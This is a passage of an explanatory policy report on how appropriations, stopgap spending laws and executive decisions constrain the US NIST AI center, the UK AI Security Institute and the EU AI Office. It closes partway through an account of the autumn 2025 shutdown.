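# How Budgets Constrain Government AI Safety Bodies, Whatever Their Legal Basis

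## Three AI safety bodies and where their money comes from

Several governments run public bodies that test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. The United States has a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, a research team within central government. The European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the American and British bodies, the AI Office also enforces rules on AI companies. All three spend public money that others must grant them.

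### Who set them up

On 1 November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) its plan for a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, one of the department's agencies. The institute's staff were to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could study new risks. The institute was also to help with the work assigned to Commerce by an executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress.

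President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute survived and stayed in NIST, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and represent American interests against foreign regulation that the U.S. government considers burdensome. Its tasks no longer included authenticating AI-generated content.

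The center's name changed again in autumn 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the center. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order covers official communications and leaves existing statutes unchanged. The center's new name is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The task list on that page matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report calls it "the US center" because it has been one unit with the same parent under all three names.

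The British institute has a similar history. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that started work in April 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park (OECD, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026). The science department announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, made a written statement to Parliament on the institute's work (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ministers needed no act of Parliament for any of this. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

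Until 2026 the AI Security Institute was clearly a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the government announced it would scrap DSIT and move AI policy, along with "engagement with the AI Security Institute", to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. By October the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade were jointly issuing the AI minister's speeches, including Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Yet at the end of November the institute's own website still placed it within DSIT, on the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The July announcement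 does not settle which department holds the institute's budget, because "engagement with" a body is not quite the same as ownership of it.

The institute also has no legal right to demand access to an AI model. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Sixteen months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in the country's defences.

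The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis, though the Commission created it by its own decision, on 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots, usable for many tasks), require information from the companies that make them, and impose sanctions. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes the office as the part of the Commission that does this work, with more than 125 staff in six units. Only one of the six has "AI Safety" in its name, while others promote robotics, innovation and AI in health.

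As adopted in 2024, the Act defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats references to the office as references to the Commission. The legal duties therefore belong to the Commission as a whole. The Act doesn't set the number of people assigned to them, so the Commission decides that separately.

### Permission and payment

A government can permit a body to exist without funding it, though talk of "backing" or "establishing" an institute tends to obscure the difference. Commerce announced the US center in November 2023, but Congress first specified money for it in the fiscal year 2024 spending bill, released the following March. The bill included up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. For the four months in between, the center had permission to exist but no money of its own,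 and anyone working on it had to use NIST's existing resources.

A body can also lose its original mandate but keep its funding. When Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, the center lost the text that had assigned its first tasks. But NIST has its own statute and Congress was still funding it, so the center's staff and budget did not immediately change.

Governments can also assign new tasks without new money. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, which gave agencies several tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. One was to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury Department. The order relied on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the coming year. Treasury had full permission to build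 it, but it was unclear where the funds would come from.

A grant of public money is usually itself a law. When Congress names the US center in a spending bill, it gives the center a kind of legal recognition that lasts one year. Distinguishing laws that stand until repealed from laws that expire unless renewed is therefore more useful than contrasting law with money. A body that depends on renewal can lose its funds because legislators fail to act, whereas ending a statutory duty requires a majority to vote for it.

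### How the money is granted

The US Congress handles money through two kinds of law. One kind, an authorization, sets up or continues a program and may name a sum that Congress could later provide, but it supplies no money itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to put the US center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Enacting that bill would not by itself change how much the center has to spend.

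The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year running from October to September. The president proposes a budget, House and Senate committees write twelve spending bills, both chambers pass them, and the president signs them. One of the twelve covers the Departments of Commerce and Justice and the science agencies. That bill funds NIST's laboratories and the US center through a shared account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS).

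Appropriations acts set funding for large accounts, and Congress tells agencies how to divide those accounts in an explanatory statement published with the act. Most of the statement lacks the force of law, but agencies have good reason to follow it because the same committees will write next year's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $81.06 billion in regular discretionary funding for the whole bill in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The center's allowance for 2026, up to $10 million, is about one eight-thousandth of that. Few members of Congress will ever debate such a small item, so it is easy to cut or overlook.

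Congress often misses the October deadline for appropriations, and agencies then run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds spending at the previous year's rate. Even after Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office releases it to agencies in portions, a step known as apportionment. A 1974 statute restricts impoundment, which is when the executive withholds money that Congress has appropriated.

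The British process has fewer stages and involves fewer people. The Treasury first negotiates a Spending Review, which sets each department's budget for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT received £2 billion for the government's AI plan in the 2025 round, including £240 million for the institute. Such a settlement is a commitment among ministers rather than a law, and they can reopen it.

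Parliament authorises spending one year at a time. The government presents a request for each department, the House of Commons votes on it, and an act puts the totals into law. MPs can in principle reduce a request, but only ministers may propose an increase, and in practice the Commons approves what ministers ask for. Because MPs vote on broad sums for each department, they don't vote on the institute's budget specifically. Ministers and officials in the parent department then divide the total. The institute is a directorate without its own budget line before Parliament, so the discussions that matter for its funding are with the Treasury and the parent department, and confusion over which department is its parent has practical consequences.

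EU institutions plan their spending furthest ahead. The Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) is a law that caps EU spending by category for seven years; the current one ends in 2027. National governments must adopt it unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent. Within those caps, the governments and the Parliament agree a budget each year from a draft by the Commission. The annual budget also limits staff posts through an establishment plan, which has no close counterpart in the other two systems. The plan lists permanent and temporary posts, and the Commission may not appoint officials beyond it. The Commission shares the posts out among its departments. To hire a permanent official, the AI Office therefore needs a free post as well as the money. Otherwise, the Commission must use contract staff, paid from budget lines outside the plan.

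### The claim and its rival

This section tests the claim that control of money constrains a government AI safety body whether it rests on a statute or on an executive decision. The weak form of the claim is undisputed, since a body with no funds can't employ anyone. The stronger form is that funders can cut, delay or redirect money enough to change what the body gets done without any change to its legal texts, and that a statute does little to prevent this. This is plausible because testing advanced AI requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire and a good deal of computing time, both of which cost money every month.

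The rival claim is that law and appointments matter more than budgets. More money would not give the British institute the legal power to compel a company to hand over a model. At the US center, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A president or a commerce secretary can do all of this without changing the budget.

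Both sides could be right about different things, since money could determine how much a body does while law and appointments determine what it does. They conflict in two kinds of case. The first is when a legislature has written a duty into statute and the funds for it shrink. The claim implies that the work will shrink too, while the rival view implies that the duty will lead to the funding being restored. The AI Office is the natural place to look, because it is the only one of the three with statutory duties specific to AI. The second is when funding holds steady while the work changes direction, as seems to have happened at the US center. Anyone defending the claim then has to show that money had some part in the change.

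That second kind of case is hard to interpret because the same people often control both a body's direction and its funding. British ministers choose the institute's leadership and divide its department's budget. An American president picks the commerce secretary, proposes NIST's budget and, through the budget office, controls the release of funds. Direction and funding also affect each other. ABC News reported that some of those who favor bringing the US center closer to the White House think this might get it more money.

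## The US center's line in the annual spending bill

The US center has no line of its own in the act that funds NIST. When Congress has named a sum for the center, it has done so in the explanatory statement. The money comes from NIST's STRS account, which also pays for fire research, quantum measurement and a neutron source. NIST's own tables usually give one total for all its AI work. To follow the center's money, a reader has to combine Congress's ceilings, NIST's totals and two presidents' budget requests.

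### Ten million dollars from a smaller account

On 5 January 2024, two months after Commerce announced the institute, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to set it up. Their letter said they understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and in measuring what AI models can do. NIST would also help form a joint research center and support a consortium through which companies could take part (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

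The senators got their $10 million, but only as a maximum and with no new money. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2024), a NIST official, reported that Congress had cut funding for the agency's research programs from $890 million to $857 million. From that smaller sum, NIST could "reprogram up to $10M" for the institute, meaning it could move money from other activities within the same account. NIST also planned to keep sixteen other areas, from cybersecurity to graphene, at the previous year's funding levels. Any money for the institute therefore had to come from another part of NIST.

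The total for the account rose from $953 million to $1.08 billion, but only because directed projects grew from $62.5 million to almost $223 million. NIST passes that money on to outside recipients, and funding for the rest of the account fell.

In those circumstances, a ceiling suited NIST's other laboratories because it limited how much the agency could take from them to start something new. The wording did not require NIST to spend any of the $10 million. NIST still planned for the full amount, with Szakal listing the institute at $10.0 million.

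### A request that a stopgap overtook

For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration requested much more. Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues described a $65 million request for AI work across the Commerce Department, with the institute as a main beneficiary (*Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*). Szakal listed a $47.7 million increase for AI research, standards and testing at NIST. Neither figure is for the institute alone, although people sometimes quote them that way.

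Congress passed no regular spending bill for that year and instead extended the previous year's funding through a full-year continuing resolution. A table in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million, exactly the 2024 amount. The account had no extra money for AI, so any growth again had to come at the expense of other laboratory work.

NIST's figures for 2025 show AI as a single item, so it is hard to establish how much of the account reached the center that year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists that item at $51.0 million and 81 positions, but NIST obligated only $38.2 million of it during the year. (An agency obligates money when it legally commits to pay it, for instance by signing a contract.) A quarter of the AI money was uncommitted when the year ended. In the same table, NIST obligated about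 97% of its quantum money and 98% of its biotechnology money.

Vacant posts don't explain the difference, because staff time came to about 83% of the authorized positions in all three programs. The AI shortfall was more likely in contracts, equipment and grants. The center is only one part of the AI item, so it is impossible to tell how much of the unspent $12.8 million NIST had meant for it.

NIST kept the money because it can carry unspent STRS funds into later years. It planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in 2026, when its new appropriation was $56.0 million. The spending was delayed, which matters more to an AI testing program than to most laboratory work because money that arrives a year late pays for tests of different models.

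### A ceiling inside a floor

President Trump signed the 2026 spending act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). This time the appropriators instructed NIST in the explanatory statement to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its ongoing AI research and measurement science. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand the work through the center. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the bill, quotes both instructions.

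"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would go against the statement if it spent only $50 million on AI. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. NIST could have followed both instructions by giving the center $3 million and spending $52 million on other AI research, though the center would then have had less than a third of the sum usually associated with it. The appropriators protected NIST's AI research as a whole but let NIST decide the center's share, up to the maximum.

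In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money. They described the 2026 result as $55 million for AI "with $10 million allocated" to the center. That was a fair guess at what NIST would do, but it overstated what Congress had secured.

In its 2027 submission, NIST gives the center an "existing base" of $11 million, which is $1 million above the $10 million ceiling. NIST's AI total for 2026, $56.0 million, is also $1 million above the $55 million floor. NIST does not account for the extra million in its explanation of the request. The center may already have had a little laboratory money, and NIST may have read the ceiling as applying only to the sum meant "to expand" the center's work. In any case, NIST seems to have treated $10 million as roughly the right amount for the center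 and not as a limit to stay well below.

In both years for which Congress wrote "up to", NIST planned to give the center the full amount or slightly more, so the lack of a guaranteed minimum has so far not reduced the center's planned funding. Plans are weaker evidence than obligations, though, as the 2025 figures for AI show, and NIST made these plans when its leaders wanted the center to grow.

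### Two figures for one request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to more than double the center's budget for fiscal 2027. The NIST submission gives the new total as $27 million. Two months later Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials, gave it as $28.0 million. Both accounts describe the same request and start from the $11 million base.

The difference is an accounting matter, which the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, makes it possible to work out. The administration wanted to raise NIST's AI total from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, an increase of $17.0 million. Of this, $0.947 million was an adjustment to the base, mostly for rising costs such as health insurance. The other $16.053 million was the expansion of the center. Adding only the expansion to the base gives about $27 million:

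$$11.0 + 16.053 = 27.053$$

Adding the whole increase gives $28 million:

$$11.0 + (16.053 + 0.947) = 28.0$$

The lower figure is the better one for the center. The $0.947 million covers cost increases for all of NIST's AI work, and the center accounts for only about a fifth of that work. The $28 million figure includes cost increases for NIST's other AI work.

The request included 34 new positions. NIST assumed it would fill them over the year, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in 2027. Apart from three administrative posts, each position has a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279. The positions include AI research scientists, evaluation specialists and two experts in offensive cyber operations.

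Salaries and benefits for the new staff would take $5.1 million in the first year, less than a third of the expansion. Research contracts would take $3.0 million, other outside services $2.1 million, communications and utilities $1.9 million, and equipment $1.8 million. Most of the money would go to things that NIST can postpone or scale back without dismissing anyone, so the budget would be easier to trim quietly than one made up mainly of salaries.

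NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, it expected the center to publish eight reports on its tests of advanced models in 2027, rising to twelve a year from 2029. Without the increase, it expected four in 2027 and five a year from 2029.

An agency asking for money has good reason to make the difference look large, and the number of reports is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. The forecast also assumes that the center will be allowed to publish its findings. ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. More money would let the center run more tests, but the officials in charge would decide whether anyone outside government could read the results.

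### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) acted first, with a draft bill dated 24 April that put $1 billion into the STRS account and reserved $274.6 million of it for directed projects. That leaves $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the $729.2 million the president had requested. The paragraph that funds the account does not mention the center. If NIST received this amount and still carried out the full expansion, it would have to cut its other laboratories slightly more than the administration had proposed.

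The committee approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Two days later it filed the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), with a committee report. Appropriators would normally put any instruction about a unit as small as the center in that report.

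The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill and an explanatory statement six months later, on 12 November. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion in total for NIST and names AI as one of several fields the money should support, but does not mention the center.

Fiscal 2027 had begun by then, and NIST was running on another continuing resolution. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted in November that the stopgap would expire on 11 December and that the two chambers were still negotiating over funding levels. In early December, the expansion was still only a request. The authorization bill that Roll Call reported on in June names a smaller sum, $20 million a year, and would not itself supply any money.

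The table sets out the sums in millions of dollars. Laboratory funding is the STRS account without directed projects.

| Fiscal year | For the center | For all NIST AI work | Laboratory funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to 10 | – | 857.2 |
| 2025 | Not shown separately | 51.0, of which NIST obligated 38.2 | 857.2 |
| 2026 | Up to 10 (NIST's base figure: 11) | No less than 55 (NIST's figure: 56.0) | 843.9 |
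| 2027, president's request | 27 | 73.0 | 729.2 |
| 2027, House bill | No sum in the STRS paragraph | No sum in the STRS paragraph | 725.4 |

### How far the wording binds NIST

If NIST had ignored the 2026 statement and spent only $40 million on AI, it would probably have broken no law. The main authority for this is the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. The Indian Health Service had for several years run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. The agency paid for it from a lump-sum appropriation, meaning a single amount for a broad purpose. It had described the program to congressional committees more than once, but no statute had ever required it. In 1985 the agency stopped treating children through the program and reassigned the staff to a national effort. Some of the eligible children sued.

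The Court ruled unanimously for the agency. The justices reasoned that Congress appropriates a lump sum partly to let the agency adapt to changing needs, and that courts have no standard for judging how the agency divides the money. Congress can remove that freedom, but only by statute. Spending expectations in committee reports are not legally binding.

The Court relied for this view on a 1975 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. House and Senate negotiators had written in a report that the Navy should adapt the Air Force's chosen fighter aircraft. The Navy picked a different design, and LTV Aerospace, which had lost the contract, protested. GAO found that the Navy had acted lawfully because the condition was in the report and the act itself contained only a lump sum. It also warned that agencies which disregard such instructions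 risk damaging their relations with Congress.

The STRS account is a lump sum of this kind, with a few restrictions. Federal Budget IQ attributes both 2026 phrases about AI to the explanatory statement. If so, under *Lincoln v. Vigil*, courts could not enforce either the floor or the ceiling unless the act itself adopted them.

Congress sometimes adopts such figures. The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 draft requires the Commerce Department to spend its economic development money "in the amounts specified in the table" in the committee's report, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) does the same with a table in its bill's explanatory statement. This wording gives a table outside the act the force of law. The House draft is less strict with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather and fisheries agency, which may depart from the amounts in the report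 if it follows the bill's reprogramming procedure.

The House drafters also used the stronger method for NIST, but only for directed projects. The law would set the exact amount for each project, and NIST could not transfer the money to anything else. A university laboratory with a directed project would therefore have a firmer claim on NIST's 2027 budget than the government's AI testing center.

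The 2026 agreement came with general rules meant to hold agencies to the explanatory statement. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to follow the statement's directions, submit a spending plan within 45 days, and get the committees' approval before cutting or reprogramming any listed program. These rules have less legal force than they seem to. Repeating an instruction elsewhere in an explanatory statement doesn't make it law. Spending acts also commonly give the statement the same effect as statements from House-Senate conference committees, but those statements aren't law either. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't control the executive through a veto that bypasses the full legislative process, and presidents have since tended to treat committee approval requirements as requests for advance notice.

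Even if the 2026 act had made every word of the statement binding, the center would still have been exposed to cuts. NIST would have had a legal duty to spend at least $55 million on AI, but the center would have had a legal maximum of $10 million and still no minimum. GAO reads "up to" in a statute as a limit on what an agency may spend.

NIST's practical reason to follow the statement is still that the same committees write its next bill and can see from its spending plan how it has divided its money. That pressure works best when a member of Congress is paying attention. The four senators who wrote in January 2024 evidently were, but an agency can't be sure that anyone will notice if it spends only $6 million under a $10 million ceiling.

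Appropriators could give the center a legal minimum by adding one clause to the STRS paragraph, though it would cover only the money in that year's act. Both chambers' 2027 drafts include such a clause for another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, which must spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing trade duties against China. That is almost exactly the amount NIST requested to expand the center.

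## Proposed cuts, stopgaps and withheld money at NIST

Congress's wording only partly determines what the US center can spend. The president proposes cuts months before any vote, Congress usually votes late, and the White House budget office then helps decide when agencies can use the money. In March 2026, NIST's budget officials were waiting for permission to spend the 2026 money, expecting the president's 2027 request within weeks and starting to plan for 2028, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026), the record of a meeting with the agency's outside advisers. The 2026 budget is the most useful one to follow because it went through a proposed cut, a shutdown, a stopgap and a long wait for permission to spend the money.

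### The requests

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to give NIST $831.9 million, about $325 million less than in 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the administration's complaint that NIST had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda." The complaint had little to do with where the cut would have fallen. According to March 2026 figures from Gates and Szakal, $175 million would have come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network that advises small manufacturers, and the other $150 million from NIST's laboratories, which would have lost 17.5% of their funding. Only the laboratory cut could have directly affected the center, because the center shares the laboratories' account.

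The request for 2027 looks three times as severe. NIST's total would fall from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million, a loss of 54%. But two-thirds of that loss consists of directed projects, which Congress adds to the budget and the president's request leaves out. In millions of dollars, the loss breaks down into directed projects, the manufacturing partnership, buildings and laboratories, in that order:

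$$663.2 + 175.0 + 40.2 + 114.7 = 993.1$$

Excluding the projects, NIST's budget would fall from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million. This cut of $329.9 million is almost the same as the one the administration had proposed a year earlier. The headline cut tripled because Congress had added so many projects in between.

Anyone comparing NIST's budget across years therefore has to exclude directed projects, commonly called earmarks. The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), normally leaves them out. The table also excludes them from the figures that Gates and Szakal presented in March and June. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

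| | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total without directed projects | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Directed projects | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
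| Headline total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

### Did Congress reject the cuts?

After the Senate passed the 2026 spending package, the Senate Commerce Committee celebrated a "bipartisan rejection of massive budget cuts" in a press release titled *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, and listed NIST among the agencies whose funding the bill "boosts".

Congress did reverse most of the president's proposed $150 million cut to the laboratories, restoring $136.7 million, or 91%. The "boost" is harder to defend. NIST's total without directed projects rose by $26.9 million, but only because Congress added $40.2 million for buildings. Laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million, after staying flat the year before. It was $890 million in 2023, so by 2026 the laboratories had about 5% less than three years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

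Earlier totals for the bill were misleading in the same way. In July 2025 a House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST. The Senate committee proposed $1.6 billion, which Friedman (2025), in *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*, reported as a $447 million increase. Congress had funded 2025 with a full-year stopgap that contained no directed projects, as Federal Budget IQ explained, so every project added to the 2026 bill looked like growth. NIST's share of these projects eventually reached $663.2 million, more than a third of all the project money in the bill that funds Commerce, Justice and the science agencies.

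NIST staff also have to manage the grants for these projects. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which funded NIST that year, let the agency keep up to 1% of the money for construction projects to cover administration, but included no such allowance for the $405.3 million of projects in the STRS account. NIST officials told their advisers in March that this strained the workforce. A 1% allowance on those projects would have provided about $4 million, a small sum for NIST but more than a third of the center's annual budget.

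The claim that Congress rejected the cuts is even weaker for 2027, at least in the House. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) put the House proposal at around $1 billion, $160 million below NIST's 2026 budget, though that comparison holds only if directed projects are excluded. House appropriators kept the manufacturing partnership at its full $175 million and provided $274.6 million for directed projects, but gave the laboratories $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the president had requested. The committee therefore protected the parts of NIST's budget that go to recipients in members' districts and cut funding for NIST's own science slightly more than the president had proposed.

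The House cut matters to the center even though the administration wants it to grow. If NIST got the House figure and still spent the requested $73.0 million on AI, it would have $652.4 million for everything else in the laboratories, down 17% from $787.9 million in 2026. Gates and Szakal also listed five other fields that NIST would try to protect, including quantum science and cybersecurity, so the remaining work would be cut by more than 17%. If NIST instead spread the House cut evenly, its AI money would fall from $56.0 million to about $48 million. Either is possible, but a director who closes other laboratories' projects to pay for one new team will face resistance within the agency, and a smaller expansion is the obvious compromise.

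### Staff losses before any vote

NIST lost staff in 2025 well before Congress voted on either request. In February of that year, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, those in their first year or two on the job. The AI Safety Institute was unusually exposed because it was little more than a year old and had hired many of its staff recently. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left that month. Press accounts put the first round of dismissals, in early March, at about 70 people across NIST, far fewer than the earlier reports had suggested. Other employees took the government's deferred resignation offer, which let them stop work and still be paid for several more months.

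The order of events doesn't support attributing these losses to the proposed cuts, because the administration didn't publish its 2026 request until May, after the dismissals. The executive reduced the staff while laboratory funding stayed level between 2024 and 2025, so this episode is evidence for the rival view that control over people matters more than control over money. The proposed cuts may well have persuaded some of the remaining staff to look for other jobs, but that is a guess.

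The losses don't appear to have fallen hardest on AI. In fiscal 2025 NIST's AI programs used about the same share of their authorized staff time as its quantum and biotechnology programs. That comparison covers far more people than the institute had, though, and it doesn't separate dismissals from posts that NIST never filled.

NIST had slightly less laboratory money in 2026 and chose gentler methods. Officials told the advisers in March that NIST planned no forced reductions and would rely on attrition, slower hiring outside priority fields, and fewer grants and contracts. One reason may be that layoffs save little at first. The 2026 act required the Commerce Department to use money it already had to pay for any personnel action resulting from a funding cut. AI is a priority field, so the center's hiring was probably safer than most, but its contracts may not have been. The AI money that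 NIST failed to commit in 2025 was most likely meant for contracts.

### Ten weeks at last year's rate

Fiscal 2027 opened on 1 October 2026 under a stopgap spending law that Congress had passed early. Senators wrote it into an unrelated bill on duty-free imports from Africa (Congressional Record, *AGOA Extension Act*). *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026) reported the House vote on 1 September, and President Trump signed the bill the next day (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026).

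The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), which contains the stopgap's spending provisions, funds agencies at their 2026 rate until 11 December. For those 72 days, about a fifth of the year, the center's $11 million base provides about $2.2 million. NIST has put the center's requested total at both $27 million and $28 million, so enacting the request on time would have provided $5.3 million to $5.5 million over the same period. By early December, the stopgap had delayed roughly $3 million of growth, assuming Congress eventually agrees to the increase.

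Agencies also may not use stopgap money "to initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no funding available in 2026. Grant recipients worry about this rule, which would stop a completely new program. It affects the center much less, because the center had money in 2026 and can keep testing models. GAO has traditionally read such wording to allow any activity that an agency could lawfully have funded the year before, even if it chose not to. Since the STRS account is a lump sum for a broad purpose, NIST could probably defend most new kinds of AI test as a continuation of its existing work.

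Less obvious features of the stopgap are the real obstacles to expansion. It directs agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going, which is hard to reconcile with hiring 34 people. It also keeps the whole account at its old rate, so each additional dollar for the center has to come from another laboratory. And managers don't know how much money they will have in the spring. Nonprofit Brief, citing several GAO studies, described agencies holding back commitments under stopgaps and then squeezing a year's work into the later months. If one of the center's evaluation contracts starts in April instead of October, it may miss several generations of models.

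Salaries have some protection. If the stopgap rate would force an agency to put staff on unpaid leave, the budget office may release personnel money faster, but only after the agency has done everything it can to cut or defer other administrative costs. The rule makes sense for keeping a workforce together, but it means agencies tend to cut or defer travel, equipment and outside services first.

None of these rules is aimed at the center. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* describes the first fifteen sections of the stopgap, which contain all of the rules, as standard for such laws. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that can't wait. Within the Commerce Department, it wrote them for 2030 census preparations, weather satellites and a broadband program, but not for NIST.

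By the first week of December, Congress had not replaced the stopgap. On 23 November the White House had sent it a 12-page list of exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) highlights $5 billion for missile defense, $2 billion for NASA's return to the moon and more than $2 billion for fighting wildfires, but does not mention NIST. The administration had asked in April to more than double the center's budget and could have used the list to ask for the increase to start early, but any such request was too small to make the news.

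Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining a new stopgap with the annual defense bill. Senators from both parties were optimistic that day, according to *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The main dispute was over the war with Iran. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the administration had suggested an extension to 31 March and some Democrats preferred February.

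An extension to 31 March would keep the center at its 2026 rate for half the fiscal year. It would also leave the decision to the next Congress, after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January lapses when the new Congress convenes. That would include the House's $725.4 million for the laboratories, though the members who wrote it would still take part in the negotiations.

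### The shutdown of autumn 2025

A year earlier, Congress had missed the October deadline without passing a stopgap, and a shutdown began on 1 October 2025. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, so they must suspend any work the law doesn't treat as essential. NIST, like the rest of the Commerce Department, furloughed staff. The shutdown ended on 12 November with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which funded most agencies at the old rate until 30 January 2026, according to Legilist's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs*.

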